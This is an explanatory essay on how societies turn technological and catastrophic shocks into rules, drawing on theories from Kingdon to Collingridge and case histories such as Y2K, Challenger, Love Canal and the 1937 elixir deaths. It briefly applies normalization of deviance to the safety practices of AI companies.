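# How societies respond to technological and catastrophic shocks, and whether effective governance follows

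## How a shock can lead to a new rule

A shock is a sudden event or discovery that makes many people aware of a danger at once, whether or not it does any harm. Examples include oil spills, reactor accidents, terrorist attacks and the 1985 discovery of a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Governments often promise new rules after a shock. Political scientists have spent about fifty years studying how often governments adopt such rules, how long this takes and what determines their content. Whether the rules make anyone safer is a separate and harder question.

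Some people expect a disaster to force governments to act. The political scientist John Kingdon, whose 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* supplied much of the field's vocabulary, wrote that disasters can "simply bowl over everything standing in the way of prominence on the agenda". *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) collected examples of commentators who hoped COVID-19 would have a similar effect in fields from foreign policy to schooling, and some people who work on AI governance now expect the same from an AI accident. Others expect governments to do nothing, do the wrong thing, or act too late. *Up and down with ecology* (Downs, 1972) argued that the American public becomes alarmed when it discovers a problem, then loses interest while most of the problem remains. DeLeo and colleagues also point out that many of the laws passed after disasters only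 put more money into existing institutions.

Optimists and pessimists can both cite the Oil Pollution Act as evidence. Congress passed it in 1990, the year after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska, and optimists can point to that quick response. Birkland (1997), in *After Disaster*, credits public outrage at the spill with ending a fourteen-year deadlock over legislation of this kind, and pessimists can point to that long delay.

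### Six steps from event to effect

Part of the disagreement comes from treating "the response" as one thing. After the event, a response must go through at least six steps before it reduces the danger, and it can fail at any of them.

1. The public and officials notice the event. Many disasters get no further than a few days of bad news, because nobody mobilises around them.
2. Investigators, journalists and politicians settle on a cause. The officials in charge may persuade people that nobody could have foreseen the event. That moves the blame from human error to chance, and chance needs no new rule.
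3. People demand action. Groups with something to lose may keep the demand small: Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that interest groups often work actively to expand an issue after a disaster or to contain it.
4. A legislature or agency adopts a proposal. After American school shootings, rival advocates fill the debate with their own accounts of the problem in order to crowd each other out, and often no law follows.
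5. Officials enforce the rule. They may lack the money or the inspectors. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) treats adoption as successful once a government has selected an idea and formally made it policy, which can happen before anyone has visited a single factory.
6. The danger falls. It may stay where it was, even if everybody complies, because the rule addresses something other than the cause.

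A political system could do fairly well at every step of its response to a shock and still fail most of the time, because the risk of failure accumulates. If a response had an 80 per cent chance of getting through each of the six steps, and the chances were independent, only about 26 per cent of shocks would end in a smaller danger. The 80 per cent figure is invented, and in reality the steps affect one another. For example, a clear cause makes the demand for action easier to organise.

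### Kingdon's three streams

The real order can differ from the list above. Kingdon described three streams of activity that run separately and in parallel. He rejected the idea that an official spots a problem, the civil service works out the options and the official then picks the best one.

The problem stream consists of the problems competing for officials' attention. Officials learn about them from statistics and evaluations of existing programmes, but Kingdon thought that problems often also need a crisis, a powerful symbol or a policymaker's own experience to draw attention to them. The policy stream contains the proposals. Researchers, congressional staff and interest groups discuss these in hearings, in articles and over lunch, gradually making them acceptable to specialists. According to *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016), a proposal must be technically feasible,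 fit specialists' values, have a tolerable cost and stand some chance of acceptance by the public and elected politicians. The politics stream covers the national mood, pressure from organised interests and who holds office.

Large change becomes possible when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics coincide. Kingdon called this short period a policy window. Policy entrepreneurs, as he called them, keep a favourite proposal ready and wait for a problem they can attach it to. Most windows close before anyone uses them. According to a summary of Kingdon's book in the Commons Library, an online collection for campaigners, this can happen because people think the problem is fixed, the crisis passes, a key official leaves, or no single alternative emerges.

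In Kingdon's model, a disaster can draw attention to a problem in a day and may shift the national mood, but it can't produce a proposal that has been through years of softening. If Kingdon is right, a law that passes within months of a disaster existed in substance before the disaster. Cairney and Zahariadis also suggest that attention to a problem may rise and last only when policymakers already know of a solution.

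The content of the rule therefore also depends heavily on which proposal was waiting. Some proposals began as answers to a different problem, or as a way to get someone elected. Petridou, Sparf and colleagues, in *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change*, cite a historical account in which George W. Bush and Dick Cheney used the political climate after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to argue for a link between Saddam Hussein and al-Qaeda, and the United States invaded Iraq. On Kingdon's terms, this was a successful use of a window, since his model does not require the solution to fit the problem.

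The model's weakness is that it can fit almost any story. *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* (Cairney, 2017) argues that most scholars apply it superficially, without connecting its concepts to their results. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* (DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis) repeats the finding of an earlier review of more than 300 articles that analysts use Kingdon's terms without shared definitions. Someone who already knows that a law passed can nearly always identify a policy window to explain it. The three streams are therefore more useful before an event, as a checklist of what is missing, than afterwards as an explanation.

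### What counts as a focusing event

Kingdon used the term "focusing event" loosely, for anything that draws attention to a problem. Thomas Birkland, a political scientist who studies disasters, narrowed it to events that researchers could measure, for example by deaths, property damage or the number of people affected. In his 1997 definition, a potential focusing event is sudden and relatively rare, and policymakers and the public learn of it at virtually the same moment. It causes harm or reveals possible future harm, and that harm falls, or could fall, mainly on a definable area or community of interest.

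The word "potential" matters because, as Petridou and colleagues stress, nobody can know in advance whether an event will substantially affect the political agenda. If a researcher uses the term "focusing event" only for events that did, then the claim that focusing events change agendas is true by definition. Birkland's criteria let a researcher list the events before looking at their consequences.

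The definition excludes many dangers that frighten people. DeLeo and colleagues argue that COVID-19, though a crisis, was not a focusing event in Birkland's sense, because it took weeks to unfold, experts had expected something like it, and it struck everywhere. The ozone hole also fits the definition poorly, because the harm it threatened had no particular location. This report therefore uses the broader word "shock". For the same reason, findings about earthquakes and oil spills may not apply to dangers that build up slowly.

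Events that do meet the definition have a political advantage because people can argue that the disaster would not have happened, or would have been milder, "if only" someone had acted. For this argument to work, people must agree on the cause, and they may still disagree about it when the event has a fixed time and place. In a conference draft, Birkland (2019) questioned his earlier assumption that such events are less ambiguous than others.

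### Downs and the fading of attention

Birkland's definition concerns the moment of alarm, while Anthony Downs was interested in what happens afterwards. In 1972, as concern about the environment was rising in the United States, he proposed an issue-attention cycle with five stages. In the pre-problem stage, the bad condition exists and is often at its worst, but only some experts and interest groups worry about it. Then a dramatic series of events brings alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm, in which the public is frightened but confident that the government can solve the problem soon. In the third stage, more people realise how much money a solution would require and how much those who benefit from the current situation would have to sacrifice. Downs's example was the car, which causes smog and congestion but which millions of people go on buying. Interest declines in the fourth stage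 as some people grow discouraged, some avoid thinking about the problem and some get bored, while a newer issue is usually starting to cause alarm. In the final, post-problem stage, the issue gets less attention, though interest occasionally revives.

Gupta and Jenkins-Smith (2015) observe that the stages are the best-known part of the article, and readers often skip the limits it sets on the cycle. Downs thought that only some problems go through the cycle. These problems tend to hurt a minority, usually under 15 per cent of the population. They arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and they do not excite the public for long. A danger that most voters felt every day would not meet these conditions.

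Downs also wrote that the agencies and programmes governments create during the period of enthusiasm almost always persist, and often have some effect after the public has moved on. Peters and Hogwood (1985) tested this in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* by coding 2,071 changes in the structure of the US federal government between March 1933 and July 1982, including the creation, replacement and abolition of agencies. Almost every policy area had at least one clear peak decade of reorganisation. In the areas where they could compare both sides of the peak, activity was on average 66 per cent higher after it than before. Their last "decade" includes two and a half extra years, which raises the later figure somewhat, and a reorganisation may change nothing except the organisation chart. Still, as Downs predicted, activity fell after its peak but on average stayed above its earlier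 level.

Peters and Hogwood also noted that Downs did not make clear whether people realise the costs before or after the government acts. The proposal may die if they realise them before, but by afterwards there is an agency whose staff and clientele will defend it and its budget. On this reading, a fast response to a shock has value even when the first rule is poor, because it creates an organisation that can improve the rule later, although that organisation may defend the poor rule instead.

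### How to tell whether a response worked

Kingdon and Birkland explain mainly how an issue gets onto the agenda and into law, and Downs explains how long the public cares. None of them follows the process as far as effective governance, which means a rule or institution that is in force, addresses the cause of the danger and measurably reduces it. Response lag is the time from the shock to a chosen point in the response. That point must be stated, because adoption, entry into force and measurable effect can be years apart.

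In an invented case, a fertiliser warehouse explodes and kills forty people. The legislature passes a Warehouse Safety Act after two months (the lag to adoption), requiring every site to hold a licence and display a hazard sign. The Act takes effect twenty-two months after the explosion (the lag to entry into force), and the ministry hires six inspectors for three thousand sites. Meanwhile, investigators find that the owner stored fuel next to the fertiliser, which the Act does not forbid. The country had about four serious warehouse fires a year before the Act and has about four a year afterwards, so there is no effect from which to measure a lag. A neighbouring country argues for four years, then bans the storage of fuel beside fertiliser and cuts its fires from four a year to one. Any ranking by date of adoption would still make the neighbouring country look slow.

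### Why famous cases mislead

Most people form their expectations about shocks from a few famous cases, which are famous partly because a law followed. Suppose that laws follow twelve of a hundred comparable shocks, and that textbooks describe those twelve and three of the others. A careful reader would conclude that four in five shocks produce a law, when the true figure is about one in eight. Closer reading would not correct this, because the textbooks omit the other eighty-five cases. A collection of notorious failures has the opposite effect and makes laws seem less likely than they are.

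Even when a law follows a shock, the shock may have mattered less than it seems, because the bill might have passed a year later anyway. The law's effect is also easy to overestimate. Shocks tend to come in unusually bad years, so the following years will usually look better even if the government does nothing.

Different kinds of evidence address different parts of this problem. A theory helps if its author says beforehand which shocks should fail to produce a rule. Detailed case histories can test whether a shock produced a proposal by showing who wrote it and when. Historians can also pick shocks after which little happened, but case histories can't show how often a given outcome follows a shock. For that, researchers need a list of shocks drawn up without regard to the outcome. Statistical studies of many events supply one, although they usually measure attention or legislation, not safety.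 Repeated polls test whether the public's alarm lasts as long as politicians assume. Experiments that randomly assign people to read about a danger can separate the effect of the news from the views of people who were already worried.

Evaluations give the most direct evidence of whether rules work, especially when they compare places that adopted a rule with similar places that did not. If a bad year is followed by a normal one, both groups will improve, so the improvement will not be mistaken for an effect of the rule. The responses to AI since 2022 help test whether patterns seen with oil spills, drugs and reactors also hold for a technology that changes within months. Few of the new AI rules have been in force long enough for anyone to measure their effect on the danger, so for now these responses are mostly evidence about the first four steps.

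## Theories of why societies respond too little, too much or too late

Kingdon, Birkland and Downs describe how alarm leads to laws and then fades. Other writers disagree about whether the response will match the danger. Some think societies usually do enough once they can see a danger coming. Others expect neglect, or panic, or rules that arrive after a technology has become too entrenched to change easily.

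### Sleepwalk bias and self-defeating predictions

The philosopher Stefan Schubert coined the term "sleepwalk bias" in a 2016 blog post, *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*. It is the habit of predicting that people will walk into a disaster they could avoid. His examples include Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would fail to avert a revolution, and forecasts of environmental disaster and exhausted resources. Schubert thinks catastrophe was possible in most or all of these cases, and that people prevented it through efforts the forecasters had left out.

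He gives two reasons for the omission: extending a trend is easier than working out how people will react to it, and forecasters confuse predictions with warnings. A prediction is what the speaker expects to happen, while a warning describes what will happen if nobody acts. Someone who phrases a warning as a prediction will look too pessimistic once people do act.

If Schubert is right, forecasts of disaster should be too gloomy on average. One reader of the post proposed testing this by collecting a representative sample of such forecasts and checking whether the disasters happened less often than predicted, but admitted that this would be hard to do.

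Some forecasters may have a reason to sound too gloomy. A warning that disaster will follow "if no action is taken" has little force, because everyone expects somebody to act. An unconditional prediction of disaster is more frightening, and if it frightens people enough, they prevent the disaster and the prediction turns out to be false. The essay *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* uses this to explain why climate scientists often sound more alarmed in the popular media than in their papers.

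A reader of that essay replied that an accurate forecast of disaster usually exists, even when people's reaction changes the probability. Suppose a forecaster announces a probability *p* of disaster, and people's reaction changes the true probability to 0.6 − 0.5*p*. If the forecaster announces 60 per cent, the true probability is 30 per cent. If the forecaster announces 10 per cent, it is 55 per cent. But a forecaster who announces 40 per cent will be right, since 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. At least one accurate forecast always exists if the true probability varies continuously with the announced one.

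There may be no forecast that stays accurate once announced if the reaction to it is all or nothing, as the passing of a law often is. Suppose a government will pass an emergency law only if the forecast risk exceeds 30 per cent, and the law would cut the risk from 50 per cent to 5 per cent. Any forecast above 30 per cent is then too high because the law passes and the risk falls to 5 per cent, while any forecast of 30 per cent or less is too low because the risk stays at 50 per cent. The essay proposes conditional forecasts, which here means announcing a risk of 50 per cent without the law and 5 per cent with it.

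### Y2K and the disaster that did not happen

Schubert also cites the Y2K bug. Many computers stored years as two digits and so might read 2000 as 1900. According to *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, by the US Senate's special committee on the bug, programmers adopted two-digit years in the 1950s and 1960s because computer memory was expensive. They expected the problem to disappear as owners replaced their machines, but it persisted, and by the late 1990s experts feared that power, air travel and government payments would fail when 2000 began.

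The United States spent an estimated $100 billion on the Y2K problem, including $8.5 billion by the federal government. When 2000 arrived, some Medicare payments were late and some credit card companies billed customers twice, but there was no serious disruption. In its final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the Senate committee judged that the spending had been necessary. Many other people decided they had been fooled. By 17 January, Newsday (2000) was mocking the warnings, and News On 6's *Y2K Hubbub Largely Forgotten* describes how those who had raised the alarm had to answer accusations of a swindle.

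An averted disaster and a false alarm look alike, because in both cases people spend money and then nothing happens. One way to tell them apart is to check what happened to those who prepared less. The committee's own evidence on this weakens its case, because countries that had started late suffered fewer failures than it had expected. Tests in the last quarter of 1999 also suggested that only 0.001 per cent of embedded chips, the small processors inside other equipment, would fail. Earlier projections had been 2 to 3 per cent, at least two thousand times higher.

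The committee answered the first point by saying that late starters learned from the countries that had gone first, did more work in the last two months of 1999 than observers had noticed, and in many cases set their clocks back. Almost ten years later, the online magazine Slate added that Britain, Canada, Denmark and the Netherlands had spent about as much per person as the United States. Several American utilities had told the Senate that their repairs prevented widespread failures, though they had an obvious interest in saying so. Leon Kappelman, an information systems professor who had worked on the preparations, guessed that 80 to 90 per cent of the money was well spent. Slate found that no government or academic body had gone back to check. The software faults were real and the fear about chips was exaggerated, but nobody knows how much less money would have been enough, so I don't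 think the evidence shows which side was right.

Y2K was also an easy problem for a society to act on in time. In an addition to his post, Schubert listed circumstances that make sleepwalking more likely: the disaster may arrive too fast or be hard to predict, voters may have more immediate concerns, the people who need to act may be in conflict or may each hope that someone else will pay, and the problem may prove technically harder than it first seemed. Y2K had a fixed, public deadline, and a bank that skipped its repairs would itself have suffered. The case shows that societies can act in time when most of these obstacles are absent.

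Readers who replied to the post gave examples of people who did sleepwalk into disaster. In 1914, diplomats had more than a month to prevent a world war and failed. Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941 while still at war with Britain, although many of its generals had ruled out another war on two fronts. The crew of the *Titanic* had over two and a half hours to load the lifeboats and did not fill them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, traders trusted the monetary authorities to prevent recessions. Another reader added climate change, which people were warned about early.

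Schubert answered that he had never denied that people sleepwalk into disasters and had claimed only that they do so less often than others think. That is fair, but his list of averted disasters can't settle how often it happens either. Some of those disasters may also have failed to happen for reasons other than people acting to prevent them. When one reader cited the absence of nuclear war as proof that humanity avoids the disasters it sees coming, another objected that the Cold War had included several very close calls and ended in a way that surprised everyone.

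### Catastrophes too rare to learn from

Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke University, argues in *The tragedy of the uncommons* (2016) that societies are most likely to neglect the worst dangers. He contrasts these dangers with the tragedy of the commons, in which people who share a resource each have an incentive to overuse it. Societies can learn from experience to solve that problem. For example, a fishing village whose catch has collapsed once can agree on limits. An "uncommons" risk is a catastrophe so rare and extreme that nobody has experience to learn from.

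Wiener (2020), in *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World*, gives three premises about risks that could end civilisation. They are too rare for regulators or the public to learn from, and too massive to arouse sympathy, which people feel most readily for a single identified victim. They are also too devastating for anyone to wait for the first one and do better next time. The 2016 article adds "underdeterrence", meaning that the prospect of punishment does too little to restrain those who create the risk. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) argues that politicians similarly gain little by considering exotic risks, because they are unlikely ever to face scrutiny for ignoring them.

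Wiener predicts that experts will worry about such risks more than the public does, whereas the public worries more than experts about familiar and vivid risks. A well-known finding seems to contradict him. Yudkowsky (2008) describes a 1978 study by Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues in which people severely overestimated the frequency of rare causes of death, so they might be expected to exaggerate the rarest dangers too, rather than neglect them.

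Societies probably respond too much to some risks and too little to others because of how people estimate risk. Under the availability heuristic, people judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of examples. Subjects in a 1978 study thought that homicide killed more people than suicide, but *Availability* reports that suicide was twice as frequent. Although homicide is rare for any one person, newspapers regularly report examples. Human extinction has no examples, so the same heuristic leads people to neglect it. Wiener calls this the "unavailability heuristic".

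Large public programmes against unprecedented dangers would count against the theory. The United States adopted a strategy for dangerous asteroids and comets in 2016, and in 2021 it produced a report on emergency protocols for an impact (National Academies, *Anticipating Rare Events of Major Significance*, 2022). This is a modest counterexample, because a planning document costs little and past asteroid impacts have left visible craters.

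Wiener concludes that the case for taking precautions before any disaster is strongest for extreme risks, but he warns that a precaution against one catastrophe may increase the chance of another. He limits the claim to extreme risks because societies can still learn from regional disasters. His argument is therefore weaker for a danger that causes smaller accidents first, if people recognise those accidents as warnings.

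### Normalization of deviance

People may fail to recognise a warning even when they have recorded it themselves. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* and described a process she called the normalization of deviance. An organisation repeatedly breaks one of its safety norms without disaster, and its staff come to regard the breach as normal.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) summarises the case. Engineers had seen and documented erosion of the O-rings, the seals in the joints of the shuttle's solid rocket boosters, but NASA took each safe shuttle return as confirmation that the erosion was tolerable. The launch schedule had slipped several times, and although engineers had once needed to show that a launch was safe, anyone who wanted a delay now had to show that it was unsafe. On the night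 of 27 January, engineers from Morton Thiokol argued against launching the next morning because the seals might fail in the below-freezing temperatures forecast. NASA launched anyway, and the shuttle broke apart after 73 seconds, killing all seven astronauts.

A vehicle with a 1 in 25 chance of disaster on every flight has about a 44 per cent chance of completing twenty flights in a row without one. Twenty successes are therefore weak evidence that the vehicle is safe, and even weaker evidence that it is safe to launch in unusual cold.

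Vaughan thought that the people who approved the launch were competent and sincerely believed it was safe, contrary to the usual story of greedy or reckless managers. Evidence that they had knowingly gambled with the astronauts' lives would count against her account. So would a finding that organisations under similar pressure usually tighten their standards after each anomaly, but this would be hard to establish because investigators rarely get inside an organisation that has not had a disaster. Barkett and colleagues cite a review of thirty-three studies that found the pattern Vaughan described in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail, but the review covered researchers who were already applying her idea. Laboratory studies of near misses provide a more controlled test.

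Barkett and colleagues argue that four mechanisms behind such failures also operate at companies developing AI:

- **Production pressure.** Competition between companies, and between the United States and China, makes safety work look like a source of delay.
- **False assurance from prior success.** Developers treat good benchmark scores and uneventful releases as evidence that the next, more capable model will be safe.
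- **Structural secrecy.** Safety teams and senior managers work in separate parts of the company, so a concern may never reach the person who decides on a release. Nobody has to hide anything for this to happen.
- **Erosion of independent oversight.** Before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, Boeing employees did much of the certification work that the US aviation regulator nominally oversaw. AI companies write their own safety policies, run the tests and enforce the results.

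The paper acknowledges that its evidence is consistent with normalization but does not prove it. A company that revises its safety policy may be lowering its standards or learning from experience. The paper proposes a test, which it leaves to future work. If the revisions follow new safety findings, the company is probably learning, and if they follow competitors' moves, it is probably normalizing. AI researchers discuss these dangers far more openly than NASA's managers did, though the paper argues that awareness is probably not enough. The theory applies best while warnings stay inside the organisation, so publicity about the AI incidents of 2026 could interrupt normalization.

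### Dread and what an accident signals

Once a danger becomes public, how strongly people react may have little to do with the number of deaths. The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards and found that two factors explained much of their fear. The first was dread, which is higher for hazards that seem uncontrollable, fatal and able to kill many people at once. The second was unfamiliarity, which is higher for hazards that are new, invisible or slow to show their effects.

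Slovic also argued that public reaction to an accident depends on its signal value, meaning how strongly it suggests that worse is coming. A small accident with an unfamiliar technology may have a high signal value, whereas a train crash may kill many people without changing anyone's opinion of trains. His theory predicts strong reactions to minor accidents with new and dreaded technologies, and weak reactions to familiar causes of death such as car crashes. The theory would be wrong if public demand for regulation simply followed the death toll.

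Sunstein (2001), in *The Laws of Fear*, a review of Slovic's work, concluded that people make many mistakes about risk and that sensible law should follow statistical evidence instead. But a strong reaction to a small accident can be reasonable. Suppose you think the chance that a new kind of plant has an accident each year is either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 20, and you are 90 per cent sure it is the lower figure. Your overall estimate is about 0.6 per cent. If the plant has an accident in its first year, you should become about 85 per cent sure that the higher figure is correct, and your estimate for the following year should rise sevenfold, to about 4 per cent, even if the accident hurt nobody.

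Statistics can also mislead by making the fear of terrorism look absurd. Nassim Taleb, in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), criticises a chart that set the causes of American deaths beside the causes that newspapers report. He argues that terrorism kills few people because it gets so much attention. As with Y2K, precautions may explain why there was little harm, but that argument could justify any amount of fear unless someone compares places that were more and less vigilant.

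### Availability cascades and Love Canal

Slovic's theory is mainly about individuals. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) explains how a fear can grow as it spreads from person to person. People with little information adopt the beliefs of those around them. If two neighbours blame the water for their children's illness, a third may reasonably believe them, and a fourth then hears three opinions that rest on the evidence of two people. Other people have doubts but keep quiet to avoid disapproval. Both processes make the danger more prominent in public discussion, which makes it seem more likely, so more people talk about it. Kuran and Sunstein call activists, companies or officials who try to start such a cascade "availability entrepreneurs".

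Their main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York. Between 1942 and 1953, the Hooker Chemical Company filled an abandoned canal with more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste, then covered it and sold the land to the local school board for one dollar. Heavy rain made the canal overflow in 1976. Officials found low levels of carcinogens in nearby basements, and in 1978 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reported that these were not threatening. By then local newspapers were printing frightening stories. Lois Gibbs, a resident, organised her neighbours and later took coffins to the state capitol to keep the story in the news. New York's governor, who was running for re-election, agreed to relocate 239 families.

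A study leaked in 1980 reported chromosome damage in eleven of thirty-six Love Canal residents, but reviewers later discredited it. A panel appointed by the governor endorsed none of the reports of serious health effects, but this had little influence. President Carter ordered the relocation of another 700 families. Also in 1980, Congress passed the Superfund law to clean up hazardous waste sites, with $1.6 billion for the first five years. By 1994 Congress had allocated $13.6 billion. In 1982 the EPA examined 6,000 samples of soil, air and groundwater and found no evidence of environmental contamination at Love Canal.

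Kuran and Sunstein's theory predicts that public alarm will exceed what the evidence supports and persist after it is corrected. The theory would lose support if demand for action fell once scientists published reassuring results. Demand did not fall at Love Canal, which is also a problem for Downs's idea that public interest soon fades. Americans still ranked hazardous waste first among environmental problems in 1987. But Kuran and Sunstein chose the case because they thought the alarm was mistaken, and they relied mainly on Gibbs's own books and one by Aaron Wildavsky. Even if they are right about Love Canal, other waste sites may have deserved the money.

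Kuran and Sunstein also accept that cascades can do good by drawing attention to long-ignored problems. The EPA had been drafting a law on abandoned waste before the publicity began, which fits Kingdon's claim that proposals precede the crisis. Kuran and Sunstein want to keep the benefits and limit the damage by insulating regulators more from public pressure and by using peer review, cost-benefit analysis and a public database of risks. If Wiener is right, some of this insulation could backfire, because officials may need public pressure to act against a kind of disaster that has never happened.

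### Higgs and the powers that remain

Superfund's growing budget illustrates another worry, that governments keep the money and powers they gain in an emergency. The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that American government grew during the world wars and the Depression and shrank after each one, but stayed larger than it would have been if its earlier trend had continued. He compared this to a ratchet. One reason is that people get used to government powers they would once have rejected.

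Evidence that governments usually return to their earlier path would count against Higgs. Peters and Hogwood found that reorganisation stayed above its earlier level after a peak, which gives him some support but doesn't show that anyone kept emergency powers. The Senate's Y2K committee, created in April 1998, is a small counterexample because it disbanded on 29 February 2000, as its charter required. But it only investigated and made recommendations, so it had few powers to give up.

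Effort may fade even where legal powers last. Slate quotes the official commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, which praised federal agencies for sharing information in the last weeks of 1999 and then added, "After the millennium alert, the government relaxed." A society could have both problems these theories describe, keeping broad powers from an old emergency while neglecting the precautions that had made it safer.

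### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), explained why even a well-intentioned government may act at the wrong time. When a technology is new, a government could change it easily but doesn't yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, companies have built factories and people have arranged their lives around the technology, so change is slow and expensive. Barkett and colleagues apply this to AI, where developers are setting safety standards while they release products.

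The dilemma predicts that early rules will often address the wrong harm and that late rules will be costly. Cheap early rules that addressed the main danger would count against it, as would harmful technologies that governments found easy to change after wide adoption. Y2K fits only the prediction about late action. Two-digit dates became very expensive to remove once they were everywhere, but programmers had understood the flaw from the beginning. They left it in place because memory was expensive and they expected the machines to be replaced. People who know about a danger may still not act early if acting is expensive and the harm is decades away.

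Collingridge advised favoring technologies that are easy to correct. Wiener similarly recommends that regulators monitor the results of each rule and review it at intervals, such as every five or ten years. This makes an early rule less risky, because a mistake can be corrected later. But businesses find it hard to invest when the rules keep changing, and reviews can't help with a catastrophe that leaves nobody to carry them out.

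### What the theories predict

These theories can all be partly right, because they concern different dangers and different stages of the response. Together, though, they share the weakness of Kingdon's model, since people can cite Wiener to explain a small response and Kuran and Sunstein to explain a large one. A forecaster choosing between them in advance would need to know whether the danger has vivid precedents, how much warning people will get and who would bear the burden of acting. In the table, "direction" means the target of the response, which may differ from the cause of the danger.

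| Theory | Size | Direction | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleepwalk bias (Schubert) | Larger than forecasters expect, and often sufficient | Towards the danger in the warnings | Before the disaster, if it is slow and visible |
| Tragedy of the uncommons (Wiener) | Too small | Towards familiar risks, away from unprecedented ones | Too late, if the first catastrophe leaves no second chance |
| Normalization of deviance (Vaughan) | Too small while warnings accumulate | Towards explaining the warnings away | After a serious accident |
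| Dread and signal value (Slovic) | Depends on dread and novelty more than on deaths | Towards new and uncontrollable hazards | Soon after an accident that seems to reveal a wider danger |
| Availability cascades (Kuran and Sunstein) | Often too large, though sometimes a useful cure for neglect | Towards whatever danger has become vivid | Fast, often before scientists have checked the evidence |
| Ratchet (Higgs) | Large in the crisis, then smaller but above the earlier path | Towards wider government powers | Quick to begin and slow to end |
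| Dilemma of control (Collingridge) | Small early, costly later | Poorly aimed early, better aimed later | Usually after the technology is entrenched |

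## Case histories of drug disasters, reactor accidents and the ozone hole

Several of these theories make claims about the order of events. Kingdon thought the proposal exists before the disaster, and Kuran and Sunstein thought alarm often runs ahead of the evidence. Researchers can check such claims by process tracing, which means following a decision step by step through drafts, committee reports, letters and memoirs to find out who wanted what, and when. The American drug laws of 1938 and 1962, the nuclear safety rules of the 1980s and the treaty on the ozone layer are all well documented. In each case a rule followed the shock, and people often cite these cases as proof that disasters produce rules, but the shock usually contributed less than this account suggests.

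### The elixir deaths of 1937

Until 1938, an American company could legally sell a lethal medicine. Under the Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906, the government could seize drugs that had false labels or were weaker than their stated strength, but companies did not have to test a drug before selling it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforced the law, had criticised the Act's gaps, but successive administrations had ignored it.

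A replacement bill existed four years before the disaster. In March 1933, Rexford Tugwell, a senior official at the Department of Agriculture, which then ran the FDA, set up a group to draft it. Senator Royal Copeland of New York introduced the bill on 12 June and later admitted he had not read all of it. David Cavers, a law professor who helped draft it, called the next five years "a campaign of attrition" in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*.

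The FDA assembled an exhibit of legal products to show what the old law allowed, and a reporter named it the American Chamber of Horrors. The FDA's *Part II: 1938, Food, Drug, Cosmetic Act*, a chapter of its official history, lists some of the products, including Banbar, a worthless treatment for diabetes; Radithor, a radium tonic that killed people slowly; and an eyelash dye that had blinded at least one woman.

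The bill had many opponents. Makers of patent medicines wanted to stop the FDA from seizing the same product in many places at once. Apple growers, who sprayed their fruit with lead arsenate, wanted the courts to have more power over limits on poisonous residues. Publishers feared for their advertising revenue, and most newspapers barely mentioned the bill. Cavers found one front-page story about it in the *New York Times* in five years, which was about a disturbance in the Senate galleries. The Federal Trade Commission, which already policed advertising, lobbied to keep the job for itself. By June 1936 both chambers had passed versions of the bill, but it died when the House voted 190 to 70 against giving the FDA even partial control over advertising.

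In the autumn of 1937, the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling Elixir Sulfanilamide, a valuable new drug against infections dissolved in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. Massengill had checked the elixir's appearance, flavour and fragrance, but had not tested it on animals or looked up the solvent in the published literature. Cavers, writing soon afterwards, estimated that it had killed at least 73 people, and perhaps over 90. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* gives the later count of 71 adults and 34 children.

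FDA inspectors recovered almost all the remaining stock. They could do so legally only because the label was false, since the word "elixir" implies alcohol and the product contained none. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no power to seize it.

### Did the deaths cause the 1938 Act?

Congress passed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act the following June, and many accounts treat the deaths as the reason. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage* (1995), an article in a medical journal, describes the Act as a reaction to them. In *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), the political scientists Carpenter and Sin examine this belief using the papers of Copeland, the FDA, congressional committees and the American Medical Association. They call it the tragedy narrative of regulation, in which a dramatic event rouses the public and politicians respond with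 a law. Its main rival is capture theory, which holds that industries obtain the regulation that suits them.

Whether the tragedy narrative holds up depends on whether it is meant to explain the law's existence, its date or its contents. It looks weak as an explanation of the law's existence. Cavers wrote that there was seldom reason to doubt that some law would pass. The industries mostly wanted a mild law rather than none, because defeating the bill outright might have convinced consumers that the companies had something to hide.

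The FDA history makes a stronger claim about the timing, that public outcry pushed the stalled bill through Congress. But Cavers suspected that only a small fraction of the public knew about the law even after it passed. Five months later, consumer organisations were still writing to the FDA to ask what had happened to the bill.

The drug bill might have passed in 1938 even without the deaths, because Congress had resolved the dispute over advertising that had blocked it two years earlier. In the summer of 1937, before anyone had died, Representative Clarence Lea of California planned to settle that dispute by adding new powers for the Federal Trade Commission to a separate bill. Congress approved the separate bill in March 1938.

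The opposition continued even after a hundred deaths. In the spring of 1938, the apple growers persuaded a House committee to add a clause letting any federal district court block a new regulation. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Agriculture, said that keeping the 1906 law would be better than accepting the clause. The House passed the bill with the clause on 1 June, and only a late compromise with the Senate made the bill tolerable to the FDA. President Roosevelt signed the Act on 25 June.

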